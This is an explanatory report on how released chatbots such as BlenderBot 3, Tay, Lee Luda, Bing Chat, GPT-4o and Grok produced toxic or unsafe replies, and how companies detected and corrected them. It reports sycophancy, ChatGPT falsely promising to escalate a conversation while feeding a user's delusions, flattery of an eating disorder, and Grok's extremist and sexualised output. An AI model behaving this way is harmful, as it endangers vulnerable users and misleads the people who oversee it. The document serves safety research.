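# Toxic and Unsafe Chatbot Outputs After Public Release: Feedback, Safety Classifiers and Model Updates

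## How a released chatbot is monitored and corrected

Most current chatbots run on a large language model, a neural network that is trained on a great deal of text and produces its reply a word or part of a word at a time. Because the replies aren't written in advance, nobody can read them all before release. Companies test their models first, but the public brings subjects and provocations that the testers did not think of, and some replies turn out insulting or dangerous. The company then has to find those replies and make changes so that fewer of them reach people.

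BlenderBot 3 is an unusually well documented case. Meta released it as a research demonstration on 5 August 2022, on a public web page for adults in the United States. It was far weaker than today's chatbots, but Meta published the design of its safety system, many of its conversations and the results of retraining it.

### What counts as a bad reply

Toxic language is the narrower category and covers insults, slurs and hateful statements about a group. Researchers disagree about exactly what counts. In *Recipes for Safety in Open-domain Chatbots*, Xu, Ju and colleagues (2020) set out the safety design that BlenderBot 3 later followed. They noted that people in the field used "hate speech", "cyberbullying", "profanity" and several other terms more or less interchangeably. Their annotators had to guess how much of the population would call a reply unsafe: almost nobody, under 10%, under half,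 or more than half.

"Unsafe" is a broader category than "toxic", and an unsafe reply can be polite. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) lists scams and the promotion of suicide, self-harm and eating disorders among the prohibited uses of ChatGPT. It also describes blocking attempts to produce sexual content involving minors. Encouraging a user's delusions is unsafe too. Adler (2025), in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, reviewed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and a man named Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, in replies that a list of banned words would not catch, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that the fate of the world lay in his hands and that signals from his future self were evidence he could not die.

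### One message through BlenderBot 3

When a user asks BlenderBot 3 what it thinks of a politician, the bot first runs safety checks on the message (Shuster, Xu and colleagues, *BlenderBot 3*, 2022). If the message fails, the bot changes the subject. Otherwise, the model decides whether to search the internet or look up notes stored from the conversation, and then drafts a reply.

Two checks screen the chatbot's draft reply before the user sees it. A safety classifier, a separately trained model that labels text as safe or unsafe, processes the draft together with the conversation so far, and a keyword list flags particular words. A classifier placed between the chatbot and the user is called a filter. If the draft fails either check, the user gets a canned response, a prepared safe reply, instead. In the 2020 design by Xu and colleagues, one version of this response began "Hey do you want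 to talk about something else?" and proposed a topic drawn at random from a list of 1,087 harmless ones. The program then added the canned response to the conversation history so that the model could continue from it. BlenderBot 3 worked similarly, with extra messages for self-harm and for medical subjects such as covid.

Meta trained this classifier on three datasets: Wikipedia comments that included personal attacks, messages that paid workers wrote to fool an earlier classifier, and conversations in which paid workers tried to goad a chatbot into saying something offensive. All three predate the launch of BlenderBot 3, so they include none of the public's conversations with it.

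A safety classifier may let an unsafe reply through or replace a harmless one, which is called over-blocking. The launch announcement, Meta AI's *BlenderBot 3* (2022), concedes that a bot that steers away from sensitive topics may seem off topic or dull. BlenderBot 2 had instead been trained to produce the safe reply itself. Shuster and colleagues chose a separate classifier because their evaluations indicated that it was safer and kept the conversation engaging. Engineers can also improve a separate classifier without changing the chatbot, but it needs extra computing, and anyone who downloads an openly released model can leave the classifier out.

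Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes several classifiers that run at once on conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, each aimed at one type of harm. When a classifier detects a problem, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and it stops the answer entirely only in a narrow set of cases. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), some risks become visible only across a long conversation in which each message looks harmless, so the company's human reviewers assess flagged activity along with the surrounding conversation.

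### What happens to a reply that slips through

BlenderBot 3 users could press a thumbs-down button on an offensive reply. They then chose a reason from a menu: off topic, nonsensical or incorrect, rude or inappropriate, spam, or something else. The bot apologised with a template message and sometimes asked what it could have done better.

Pressing the button did not immediately change the model. Meta retrained it in large batches, well after the conversations had ended. Meta had some reason to wait, since users can try to teach a chatbot abuse or falsehoods. Shuster and colleagues wrote that nobody should deploy a model trained on data from users before studying how that training affects its safety.

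*Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023) describes the slow work of labeling messages. Three paid annotators judged each message in a sample good or bad and gave a reason, and the majority vote became the label. The researchers also tried discarding the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes of users who disagreed too often with a model's predictions, assuming those users were careless or hostile.

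Engineers can use the labels to retrain either the filter or the chatbot. To retrain the filter, they add the unsafe replies it missed to its training examples. To retrain the chatbot, they first train a reward model on the human judgements to predict whether a reply is good or bad. The reward model can label far more replies than people could read. Training then makes the chatbot more likely to give good replies and less likely to give bad ones. Finally, engineers compare the new system with the old one and release it to the public, and data collection starts again. This process produced BlenderBot 3x, the successor to BlenderBot 3.

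All of this depends on the complaint reaching the company. When Brooks realised what had happened to him, he told ChatGPT that OpenAI needed to know. ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation internally for review, which Adler counts among the chatbot's false promises.

### What a company can change

Retraining is only one way to correct a released chatbot, and usually the slowest. Companies rarely publish how long corrections take, so some of the speeds below are inferred from the work involved.

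| Change | Speed | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt: standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation | Hours | Every conversation, as far as the model follows the instructions |
| Filter threshold: the score above which the filter blocks a reply | Hours | Every screened reply, so a stricter setting blocks more harmless ones too |
| Filter retraining | Days to weeks, once labelled examples exist | The kinds of reply in the new examples; the chatbot's drafts stay as they were |
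| Model retraining | Weeks to months | The drafts themselves, with possible side effects on other behaviour |
| Rollback to an earlier model | Days | Everything in the withdrawn update, good changes included |
| Limits on use: age rules, closed topics, paused accounts | Hours for one account, longer for a new rule | Only the people or subjects that the limit covers |

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. OpenAI began rolling the update back on 28 April, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also changed the model's instructions, known as the system prompt, at about the same time. Willison (2025), a programmer who compared the old and new prompts on his blog, quoted an OpenAI employee saying that a first fix had gone live "last night". Neither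 measure fully solved the problem, and OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it was also refining its training techniques.

Retraining BlenderBot 3 took far longer. The experiments used conversations from 5 August to 17 November 2022, and the report appeared in June 2023, ten months after launch. A company in a hurry could presumably move faster than this research schedule, but retraining a filter would still take much less computation. The classifiers in the 2020 paper had at most 622 million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, compared with 175 billion in the largest BlenderBot 3.

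Companies can restrict how people use a chatbot without changing the model or its safety filter. Meta required BlenderBot 3's users to be over 18 and to agree not to intentionally provoke offensive statements. *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that ChatGPT will be able to end chats in which someone appears to be fixating on violence, and that OpenAI may pause an account after several chats end this way.

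### Counting bad replies

To know whether a correction worked, developers have to count unsafe replies. They need a grader, which is a classifier, a language model or a person that scores replies for measurement but doesn't block them. When Shuster and colleagues tested BlenderBot 3 without its filter, they used three graders (a trained classifier, a word-matching program and Perspective API, a public tool for scoring toxicity) and counted a reply as unsafe if any of them flagged it.

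A company can use the same classifier to filter replies before users see them and to grade them afterward. But if it also uses the same threshold for both, it will count zero unsafe replies among those users saw, however many got through. Flagging unsafe replies helps users only if the company connects the flags to a block, a warning or a human reviewer. Adler found that OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag the messages ChatGPT sent to Brooks, yet the conversation ran for nearly a month.

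A hypothetical example illustrates the basic measures. A chatbot drafts 10,000 replies, human reviewers correctly identify which are unsafe, and a classifier labels the same replies.

| | Classifier says unsafe | Classifier says safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly unsafe | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Truly safe | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
| Total | 278 | 9,722 | 10,000 |

Prevalence is the true share of unsafe replies, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. The flag rate is the share that users or a classifier mark as unsafe, here 278 in 10,000, or 2.8%. A flag rate can also be well below prevalence. BlenderBot 3's users flagged about 0.1% of its replies as inappropriate, while paid annotators flagged 1.1%.

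Recall is the share of unsafe replies that the classifier catches, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of safe replies that it wrongly flags, here 198 out of 9,900, or 2%. Because safe replies are so much more common than unsafe ones, 198 of the 278 flagged replies, about 71%, are safe. A lower threshold would raise both recall and the false positive rate.

Plain accuracy is close to useless here, because a classifier that called everything safe would be right 99% of the time. Researchers therefore often report F1 on the unsafe class, which combines recall with precision, the share of flagged replies that really are unsafe (80 out of 278, or 29%):

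F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is about 42% in the example, but it depends heavily on the share of unsafe replies in the test. In the test set that Xu and colleagues built in 2020 from conversations with deliberately provocative workers, 944 of 2,598 messages were offensive, or 36%. The example classifier would have an F1 of about 87% there if its recall and false positive rate stayed the same. F1 on one collection of conversations is therefore a poor guide to F1 on another, unless the share of unsafe messages is similar.

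### Four reasons a measured rate can fall

If the classifier in the example acts as the filter, it blocks 80 of the 100 unsafe drafts. The other 20 reach users, a rate of 0.2% of all replies. A year later, the company reports a rate of 0.1%.

Either the model or the filter may have improved. If the model improved, it now drafts 50 unsafe replies in 10,000, and the old filter catches 40 of them, so 10 get through. If only the filter improved, the model still drafts 100 unsafe replies, but the filter's recall has risen to 90%, so 10 again get through.

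The users may have changed. If fewer of them try to provoke the chatbot, the same model may draft only 50 unsafe replies, of which the same filter lets 10 through. The effect can be large. In tests by Shuster and colleagues, graders flagged 1.1% of the unfiltered BlenderBot 3's replies in safe conversations and 27.8% in conversations that were both unsafe and adversarial. One way to hold the users constant is to reuse their messages. OpenAI takes recent conversations, removes the old model's answer and has a candidate model write a new one.

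The reported rate of unsafe replies can also fall because the company has switched graders. For example, the model may still draft 100 unsafe replies and the filter may still block 80, so 20 reach users. If the new grader flags only 10 of those 20, the reported rate halves even though users saw as many unsafe replies as the year before.

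## Public failures and what companies changed afterwards

When a chatbot fails in public, the company usually explains what went wrong and announces a fix, but it seldom publishes the rate of unsafe replies before and after the fix. The well-known failures still show how companies learned of the problem, how fast they acted and which corrections they chose under pressure.

### Tay and Lee Luda

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Within hours, Tay was repeating users' racist and political remarks and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. When one user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied "it was made up" and added a clapping emoji. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes that exchange in a collection of documented chatbot failures.

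Tay had tweeted more than 96,000 times when Microsoft suspended its account, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Peter Lee, Microsoft's head of research, apologised two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*). In the apology, *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft promised to bring Tay back only once it could better anticipate malicious intent. Tay reappeared briefly by accident the following week but never returned after that.

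Microsoft blamed Tay's offensive remarks on a coordinated attack by some users. That explains the remarks Tay repeated from users better than the ones it composed itself. Microsoft also had reason for confidence, because about 40 million people were using XiaoIce, its chatbot in China. But Twitter's users treated Tay very differently, and a chatbot that behaves well with one group of users may behave badly with another.

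The chatbot Lee Luda (spelled "Iruda" in some English reports) lasted about three weeks. The South Korean startup Scatter Lab gave it the character of a 20-year-old student whom users could message like a friend. Bu reported in *Hate Speech and Personal Information Leak Allegations... AI 'Iruda' Controversy Continues* that by 11 January 2021 the bot faced accusations of homophobia and sexism, and users suspected that it was leaking personal information. Scatter Lab had trained Luda on private KakaoTalk messages collected from users of its other services. Choi reported in *Sexual Harassment, Homophobia, and KakaoTalk Chat Collection?* that the discovery of this practice contributed to an online movement to suspend the service.

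Scatter Lab withdrew Luda and said on 15 January that it would destroy both the database and the dialogue model once two government agencies had finished investigating (Koo, in *AI Chatbot 'Iruda' DB and Deep Learning Model to Be Discarded*). The data protection regulator fined the company that April, according to Yonhap's *Developer of AI chatbot service fined for massive personal data breach* (2021). Destroying the model dealt with the privacy complaint but did nothing to ensure that the next model, trained on other conversations, would be less hateful.

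By August 2022 Scatter Lab was running an open test of Luda 2.0, and its chief executive presented an ethics checklist for chatbots at a government forum. Cha's *The Homework Left by 'Iruda'* describes the checklist but gives no rate of unsafe replies for either version. The company's lawyer later told Moon (2025) that it had built new anonymisation processes, hired outside experts and "redefined the product" (*This is the AI chatbot captivating 1 million Korean teens*). None of this measures what the bot said afterwards. In April 2025 a reviewer found profanity rampant on Zeta, Scatter Lab's later platform of chatbot characters, which is open to users from the age of 14 (Asia Economy's *Mainly Used by Teens and Young Adults*). But Zeta is a different product, and one reviewer's impression of it can't settle whether Luda 2.0 was safer than the original.

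### Bing Chat

Microsoft opened a limited preview of Bing Chat, a chatbot attached to its search engine, on 7 February 2023. Users soon published conversations in which it became hostile or declared its love. In the best-known conversation, it urged New York Times columnist Kevin Roose to leave his wife.

About a week after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that the problems arose in long sessions of 15 or more questions. The company said that a very long conversation can confuse the model about which question it is answering, and that the model sometimes picks up the user's tone. Both explanations are plausible because a chatbot's program feeds the earlier conversation back to the model with each new message, so a strange or angry exchange becomes part of the input for the next reply. Microsoft said that such replies took a lot of prompting to provoke and that most people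 would not run into them.

The same post reported that 71% of users' ratings of the AI answers were thumbs-up. Most of the rated answers were presumably ordinary search results, so the figure could stay high even if the longest chats went very badly.

On 17 February Microsoft limited each conversation to five questions and each user to 50 questions a day, then relaxed the limits in steps over the following weeks. The cap prevented the long conversations in which the model misbehaved, without changing the model itself. It also ended long conversations that were going well, which is a form of over-blocking. It is hard to say how many people this affected. After a month, Mehdi reported in *The New Bing and Edge* that users had made more than 45 million chats, at roughly three per session. Most sessions were therefore probably far too short to go wrong in the way Microsoft described, although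 the average includes weeks in which the cap made long sessions impossible.

### The GPT-4o update

The flattering version of GPT-4o is the best documented of these failures, because OpenAI published two accounts of how it trained, tested and withdrew the model. OpenAI calls the problem sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with users and praise them whatever the merits. Some of the results were silly, and others were dangerous. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* (2025), a newsletter article, repeats an example from Bloomberg in which a user feigned an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT replied with "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

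OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards replies according to several signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately, including fresher data and better use of the chatbot's memory of past conversations. One change added a reward signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

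An invented example illustrates how a useful signal can do this. Suppose that the total reward is a weighted average of two scores, where *w* is the weight on user approval:

reward = (1 − *w*) × primary score + *w* × approval score

In a hypothetical example, an honest reply has a primary score of 0.8 and an approval score of 0.5, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. The combined score gives approval a weight of *w* and the primary score the remaining weight. When *w* is 0.1, the honest reply scores higher, at 0.77 to 0.63. When *w* is 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68, and training pushes the model towards flattery. The order changes once *w* exceeds one third, even though the replies and what the two signals measure stay the same. OpenAI has not published its real weights.

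Before release, OpenAI ran the candidate model on fixed sets of test questions, which it calls offline evaluations. The results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like the new model.

The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, with some questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Sycophancy usually affects users who are not malicious, and OpenAI had no release test for it, even though its published rules for model behaviour discourage it and staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o for some time.

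Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model, said this one's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and several worried more about tone and style. The company chose to rely on two sets of favourable numbers over these impressions and released the model, which it later called the wrong decision.

An A/B test of user approval is bad at finding this kind of fault. Suppose users approve of 70% of the old model's replies and 72% of the new one's, and the new model also gives one dangerous reply in every thousand. Even if everyone who received a dangerous reply pressed thumbs-down, approval would fall by at most a tenth of a percentage point, and the new model would still lead by at least 1.9 points. In practice, someone who hears that a reckless plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up. In that case, the most harmful replies raise the score,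 and a company that uses the votes for both training and testing counts those replies as good in both.

OpenAI began rolling out the model on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. It monitored early usage and user feedback for two days and by Sunday had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night, started the rollback on Monday and completed it about 24 hours later. The episode lasted about five days, at a time when, according to OpenAI, 500 million people were using the product each week. OpenAI could end it that quickly because the previous model was still available.

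OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception, unreliability or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B results look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It had released this update with little explanation, and said it would announce even subtle updates in future, along with their known limitations. It was also revising how it used feedback in training to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, which is harder to collect than a vote on a single reply.

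These commitments are sensible and address the failure that OpenAI described. But neither account includes a measurement of how sycophantic the model was before the update, during it or after the rollback. The restored version still had the problem. In May 2025, after the rollback was complete, ChatGPT encouraged Allan Brooks's delusions in a conversation that lasted weeks.

### Grok

Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, replies publicly on Musk's social network X when someone tags it. In July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts the same day. In an apology on 12 July, the company blamed a change to the instructions given to the model. It said the change had been live for 16 hours and had led Grok to echo extremist posts by X users. xAI removed those instructions and said the underlying language model was not the cause. If so, testing the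 language model alone could not have found the fault.

The second scandal came in late 2025 and early 2026, when X users could ask Grok to alter photographs of real people, and some used it to undress children or put them in sexualised positions. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The figure comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that extrapolated it from a sample of Grok's images. It is somewhat uncertain, but the other cases lack even an estimate.

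Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reported that X first responded by warning users that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. On 9 January X restricted image generation through Grok's account to paying subscribers, which reduced the number of people who could use it to make sexual deepfakes. On 14 January it announced a block on editing pictures of real people into revealing clothing.

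Vergnolle, who studied X's duties under the European Union's Digital Services Act, argues that the failure began well before the images appeared. The Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services. X had produced three annual reports without mentioning Grok, and in one of them it classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025. Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of that year.

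Regulators have been much slower than the companies. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened its investigation in January 2026 and can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater. On 14 October, Ofcom (2026) still called the matter an investigation. The same update covered X's first quarterly report on hate and terror content. Telecompaper's *Ofcom updates on X content monitoring and Grok investigation* says that X was reviewing users' complaints faster but that Ofcom still doubted how effectively X removed illegal material. Those results do not measure Grok's output.

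The European Commission had not decided its own Grok case by 3 December 2026, according to Vergnolle. It has fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, but for other breaches, including the design of X's blue checkmarks. X is contesting that fine in court with US government support (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). An EU ban on AI tools that undress people in pictures took effect the same week Vergnolle wrote. She questions whether Europe needed a new rule more than it needed to enforce existing ones.

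### The cases compared

| Case | What users saw | How the company could tell | Time to first correction | Correction | What it offered as evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, 2016 | Racist tweets, Holocaust denial | Public tweets, press | About a day | Withdrawal | An apology; Tay did not return |
| Lee Luda, 2021 | Homophobic and sexist replies, suspected data leaks | Users' complaints, press | About three weeks after launch | Withdrawal, destruction of the model, relaunch | An ethics checklist and a description of new procedures |
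| Bing Chat, 2023 | Hostile or infatuated replies in long chats | Feedback from the preview, published chats | Ten days after launch | Limit on conversation length | 71% approval, measured before the limit |
| GPT-4o, 2025 | Flattery, support for harmful plans | User feedback, internal monitoring | Three days after rollout began | New system prompt, then rollback | A detailed account of causes, no rate of sycophancy |
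| Grok posts, 2025 | Praise of Hitler | Public posts on X | Same day | Deleted posts, removed instructions | An account of the cause |
| Grok images, 2026 | Sexualised pictures of real people, including children | Public posts on X, press | Within weeks | Limits on who could make images, block on some edits | An announcement of the restrictions |

Each company first made a correction that did not require training a new model. Retraining would have been too slow for companies that wanted results by the next morning. Luda 2.0 is the only case in the table where the remedy included a replacement model, which took more than a year and a half to reach open testing.

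### What public incidents can establish

A screenshot can show that a chatbot produced a particular reply, and an announcement can show which correction the company chose, but neither shows how common such replies were. Tay posted 96,000 tweets, but we can't calculate what share were offensive without a count of the offensive ones. The same few screenshots could exist whether Tay posted a hundred offensive tweets (about 0.1%) or ten thousand (about 10%).

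Outsiders find it even harder to judge whether the correction worked. Tay and the first Luda went offline, so they could not be tested again. When a chatbot stays online, the scandal changes who uses it. Curious people come to provoke it and then lose interest, and journalists move on, so complaints may fall even if the correction did nothing.

Companies also have an interest in how they explain a failure. Microsoft and X both blamed users at first. Le Jeune and colleagues attributed 15% of the incidents they collected to intentional abuse and 76% to flaws in the model. This is only one team's reading of public reports, but it suggests that intentional abuse is a minor part of the problem.

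Le Jeune and colleagues reviewed more than 700 reported incidents and found 68 text conversations documented well enough to include. In 69% of incidents, the company made no operational change. It patched the system in 19% and shut it down in 12%. These figures suggest that famous cases such as Tay, Luda and GPT-4o are unusual, and that a history based on them exaggerates how often companies make any correction after a public failure.

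The researchers then ran the recorded conversations through ten moderation systems to see whether a filter would have caught them. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 8 of the 68 and Perspective API flagged 7, and neither falsely flagged corrected versions of the same conversations. LLM Guard, which combines several detectors, caught 52 but had a false positive rate of 40%. General-purpose language models did better when the researchers gave them a list of hazards to look for. GPT-4o caught 61, with a false positive rate of about 8%.

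The low scores are partly because more than a third of the incidents involved false information, which a toxicity classifier isn't built to detect. The high scores probably overstate the language models' accuracy a little, since the list of hazards came from the same incidents. GPT-4o also drafted the corrected replies, which people then edited, and it may be more likely to rate text in its own style as safe.

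Some kinds of failure are more likely to be publicised than others. A slur from a famous company's chatbot fits in a screenshot and makes the news. A month of private encouragement to someone who is losing touch with reality is much harder to show, and the person affected may not see anything to report. Le Jeune and colleagues warn that companies can also keep incidents to themselves. People who post their chats are often experimenting, like the user who feigned an eating disorder. In *RICoTA*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2025) analysed 609 Luda conversations that users had posted to a Korean fan forum. Annotators judged that the user was testing the bot in 309 of them, for instance by raising a controversial subject or trying to train it into a sexual role. Luda users who never posted their chats may have behaved quite differently.

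The RealHarm collection also includes an exchange in which BlenderBot 3 called the Dutch politician Marietje Schaake a terrorist. That one exchange doesn't show how often the bot's other replies went wrong.

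## What user reports and conversation logs reveal

Meta did publish rates for BlenderBot 3, though they differ about tenfold depending on who was judging.

### Four figures for one chatbot

At launch, Shuster and colleagues reported that users had flagged 0.16% of replies from the largest BlenderBot 3 model as rude or inappropriate. In a note dated three days later, Joelle Pineau, who ran Meta's fundamental AI research, added a figure of 0.11% to the launch post. In the conversations that Xu and colleagues analysed for their 2023 paper, the flag rate was about 0.10%, but paid annotators judged 1.1% of the replies they reviewed to be inappropriate.

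The drop from 0.16% to 0.10% may well be due to chance. The launch figure comes from only about 15 flags in 9,197 replies. With so few flags, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09% to 0.27%, a range that includes both later figures. Pineau's figure is much more precise because it comes from roughly 290 flags in 260,000 replies.

Shuster and colleagues also released a smaller version of the bot, with 3 billion parameters, to the public. Users flagged 0.04% of its 15,088 replies, or about six, which was a quarter of the larger model's rate. The public used the two versions at different times, and Shuster and colleagues warned that the numbers might not be comparable. In laboratory tests without the filter, graders flagged the smaller model's replies more often than the larger one's in three of four kinds of conversation.

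The 2023 data are a far better record. Xu and colleagues analysed 227,637 conversations containing 2.76 million bot replies, all from adults who had agreed to share them. They report that the full release, which includes later conversations, has more than 353,000 conversations. About 31% of users gave at least one reply a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and 19% of conversations contain such a vote, but more than 95% of the bot's replies received none.

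### Why annotators found ten times as many

Unlike annotators, who had to judge every reply in their sample, users could ignore the feedback buttons, and mostly did. In *The HCI Aspects of Public Deployment of Research Chatbots*, Behrooz, Ngan and colleagues (2023) watched 40 people chat with the bot for 10 to 20 minutes each and then interviewed them. To vote on a message, participants had to break off the conversation and think about something else. "While I'm having a chat, I'm into it," one said. Participants nevertheless rated their willingness to give feedback at about 4 out of 5, so ignoring the buttons doesn't necessarily mean that users are unwilling to help.

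Users left most bad replies of every kind unreported. Annotators rated 16.9% of the bot's replies bad, nearly eight times the share that users gave a thumbs-down (about 2.2%). For inappropriate replies, the annotators' figure of 1.1% was eleven times the users' 0.1%. Most of that difference is therefore probably due to users' general tendency not to report bad replies, and these replies were only somewhat less likely to draw a complaint than other bad ones.

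The 1.1% rate is an estimate from a sample. Xu and colleagues had annotators rate about 13,000 messages for this comparison, roughly half of them from the bot, so the rate is probably based on about 70 inappropriate replies. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be between about 0.8% and 1.4%. Three annotators rated each message and the majority decided, so a remark that offended only one of them counted as acceptable.

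Users who tested or abused the bot received inappropriate replies more often than other users but reported a smaller share of them. Xu and colleagues classed these users' conversations as "adversarial" and the rest as "standard". Annotators found 0.59% of the bot's replies inappropriate in standard conversations and 2.4% in adversarial ones, but users flagged replies at nearly the same rate in both, 0.099% and 0.104%. Even if every flag was correct, users reported about one inappropriate reply in six in standard conversations and one in 23 in adversarial ones. Users who deliberately provoke an inappropriate reply have little reason to report it.

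The division into adversarial and standard conversations is cruder than the names suggest, because nobody read the conversations to sort them. Xu and colleagues used the deployed bot's own safety classifier, and called a conversation adversarial if the classifier flagged more than 5% of its messages. In any conversation shorter than 20 messages, a single flag was enough. A user who provoked the bot in language the classifier didn't recognise counted as standard, and someone talking about a painful subject could count as adversarial. The same classifier had also screened the bot's replies before users saw them, so any kind of insult it failed to recognise reached users and didn't count towards the 5% threshold.

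Xu and colleagues called the 5% threshold "relatively arbitrary" and published results for two others.

| Flagged messages needed to count as adversarial | Adversarial share of conversations | Inappropriate replies, standard | Inappropriate replies, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | 26% | 0.59% | 2.4% |
| More than 2% | 42% | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| More than 1% | 47% | 0.3% | 1.8% |

The bot behaved worse in adversarial conversations at every threshold, but the rate for a "standard" conversation depends on the threshold. Lowering the threshold from 5% to 2% halves that rate for the same replies.

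### How many bad replies the flags caught

Annotators also reviewed all 2,272 replies that users had flagged as inappropriate and rated 45.8% of them as good. By this measure the users' flags were often wrong, but they were still informative, since annotators rated 82.5% of the replies without a vote as good. Annotators rated 38.4% of the replies flagged as off topic as good, compared with 53.2% of those flagged as nonsense. In the 2022 paper, Shuster and colleagues found that annotators upheld 79% of users' dislikes of the smaller bot, but that study counted a dislike as upheld if even one of three annotators objected to the reply.

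A flag that annotators rejected wasn't necessarily careless or malicious. For example, a user may take offence at a remark about their own religion that two out of three strangers would find acceptable. Annotators rejected 50% of flags from adversarial conversations and 44% from standard ones. The gap should have been much larger if hostile users had been filling the data with false reports, and Xu and colleagues concluded that much of the feedback from hostile conversations may have been genuine.

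These numbers give a rough estimate of how many inappropriate replies the "inappropriate" flags caught:

inappropriate replies ≈ 1.1% × 2,762,243 ≈ 30,000

flags that annotators upheld ≈ 54.2% × 2,272 ≈ 1,230

share caught ≈ 1,230 ÷ 30,000 ≈ 4%

The estimate assumes that the annotators were right and that their sample was typical of all 2.76 million replies. It favors the users in one respect, because annotators upheld a flag if they thought the reply was bad for any reason, including that it made no sense. The true figure for this button is therefore unlikely to be much higher than 4%. The calculation leaves out any offensive replies that users reported as "other" or "nonsensical".

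The published figures are also slightly inconsistent. The 2,272 flags are 0.08% of the replies, but the paper's summary of user feedback gives 0.10%. The higher rate would mean about 2,800 flags, with users catching 5% of the offensive replies. Allowing for this discrepancy and for sampling error in the 1.1% estimate, users flagged between 3% and 7% of offensive replies, so a company that relied on their reports would have missed more than nine in ten.

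Flags are still useful for finding examples to learn from. More than half of the flagged replies were bad, compared with about one in six of those that received no vote.

### How press attention changed the users

Before the public launch, Meta recruited a small number of users through advertisements. Xu and colleagues recalled that these users were much less adversarial than later ones, triggered the safety classifier less often and talked less about divisive politics. After the launch, as news stories and social media posts circulated, many conversations turned to political arguments, Facebook, Meta and its chief executive. People were now testing the chatbot and trying to get it to say rude things about Meta.

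A change like this can alter the rate of bad replies even if the bot stays the same. The annotators' rates were 0.59% for non-adversarial conversations and 2.4% for adversarial ones. If adversarial conversations supply 10% of replies before press coverage and 40% afterwards, the overall rate rises from about 0.8% to 1.3%, then falls again as people drawn by the coverage lose interest.

The flag rate may not reflect the change. Meta's first 15 flags apparently came from the calmer users that the advertisements had attracted, and they produced the highest flag rate of the three, though this could be due to chance. Adversarial users flagged only a very small share of the outputs they provoked, so having more of them would not necessarily produce more reports.

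Xu and colleagues thought that a website's design also affects how people behave on it. In LIGHT, an earlier text adventure in which people played characters and earned points for playing them well, most users behaved well towards the bots. Meta gave BlenderBot 3 a simple cartoon face. Behrooz and colleagues showed the face to half of their 40 participants, who rated the bot more favourably on nearly every question than the other half did, though most said the face hadn't affected them.

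### Logs from later chatbots

Researchers outside the large companies have assembled their own collections of conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024), in *WildChat*, collected just over a million by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024, without an account, to anyone who agreed to publication of their chats. LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations from a website where people could try 25 models. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathers 142,808 conversations that users of ChatGPT, Grok, Gemini, Claude and Perplexity had published through share links.

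Both teams relied on automatic graders because people could not read millions of messages. The graders were Detoxify, an openly available toxicity classifier, and OpenAI's moderation tool. The table shows their results alongside the annotators' judgements of BlenderBot 3.

| Conversations | Grader | User messages marked | Chatbot messages marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 3 | Paid annotators | 10.3% | 1.1% |
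| WildChat | Detoxify | 8.1% | 3.9% |
| WildChat | OpenAI moderation | 6.1% | 5.2% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | OpenAI moderation | 3.1% | 4.1% |
| ShareChat | Detoxify | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| ShareChat | OpenAI moderation | 2.9% | 3.2% |

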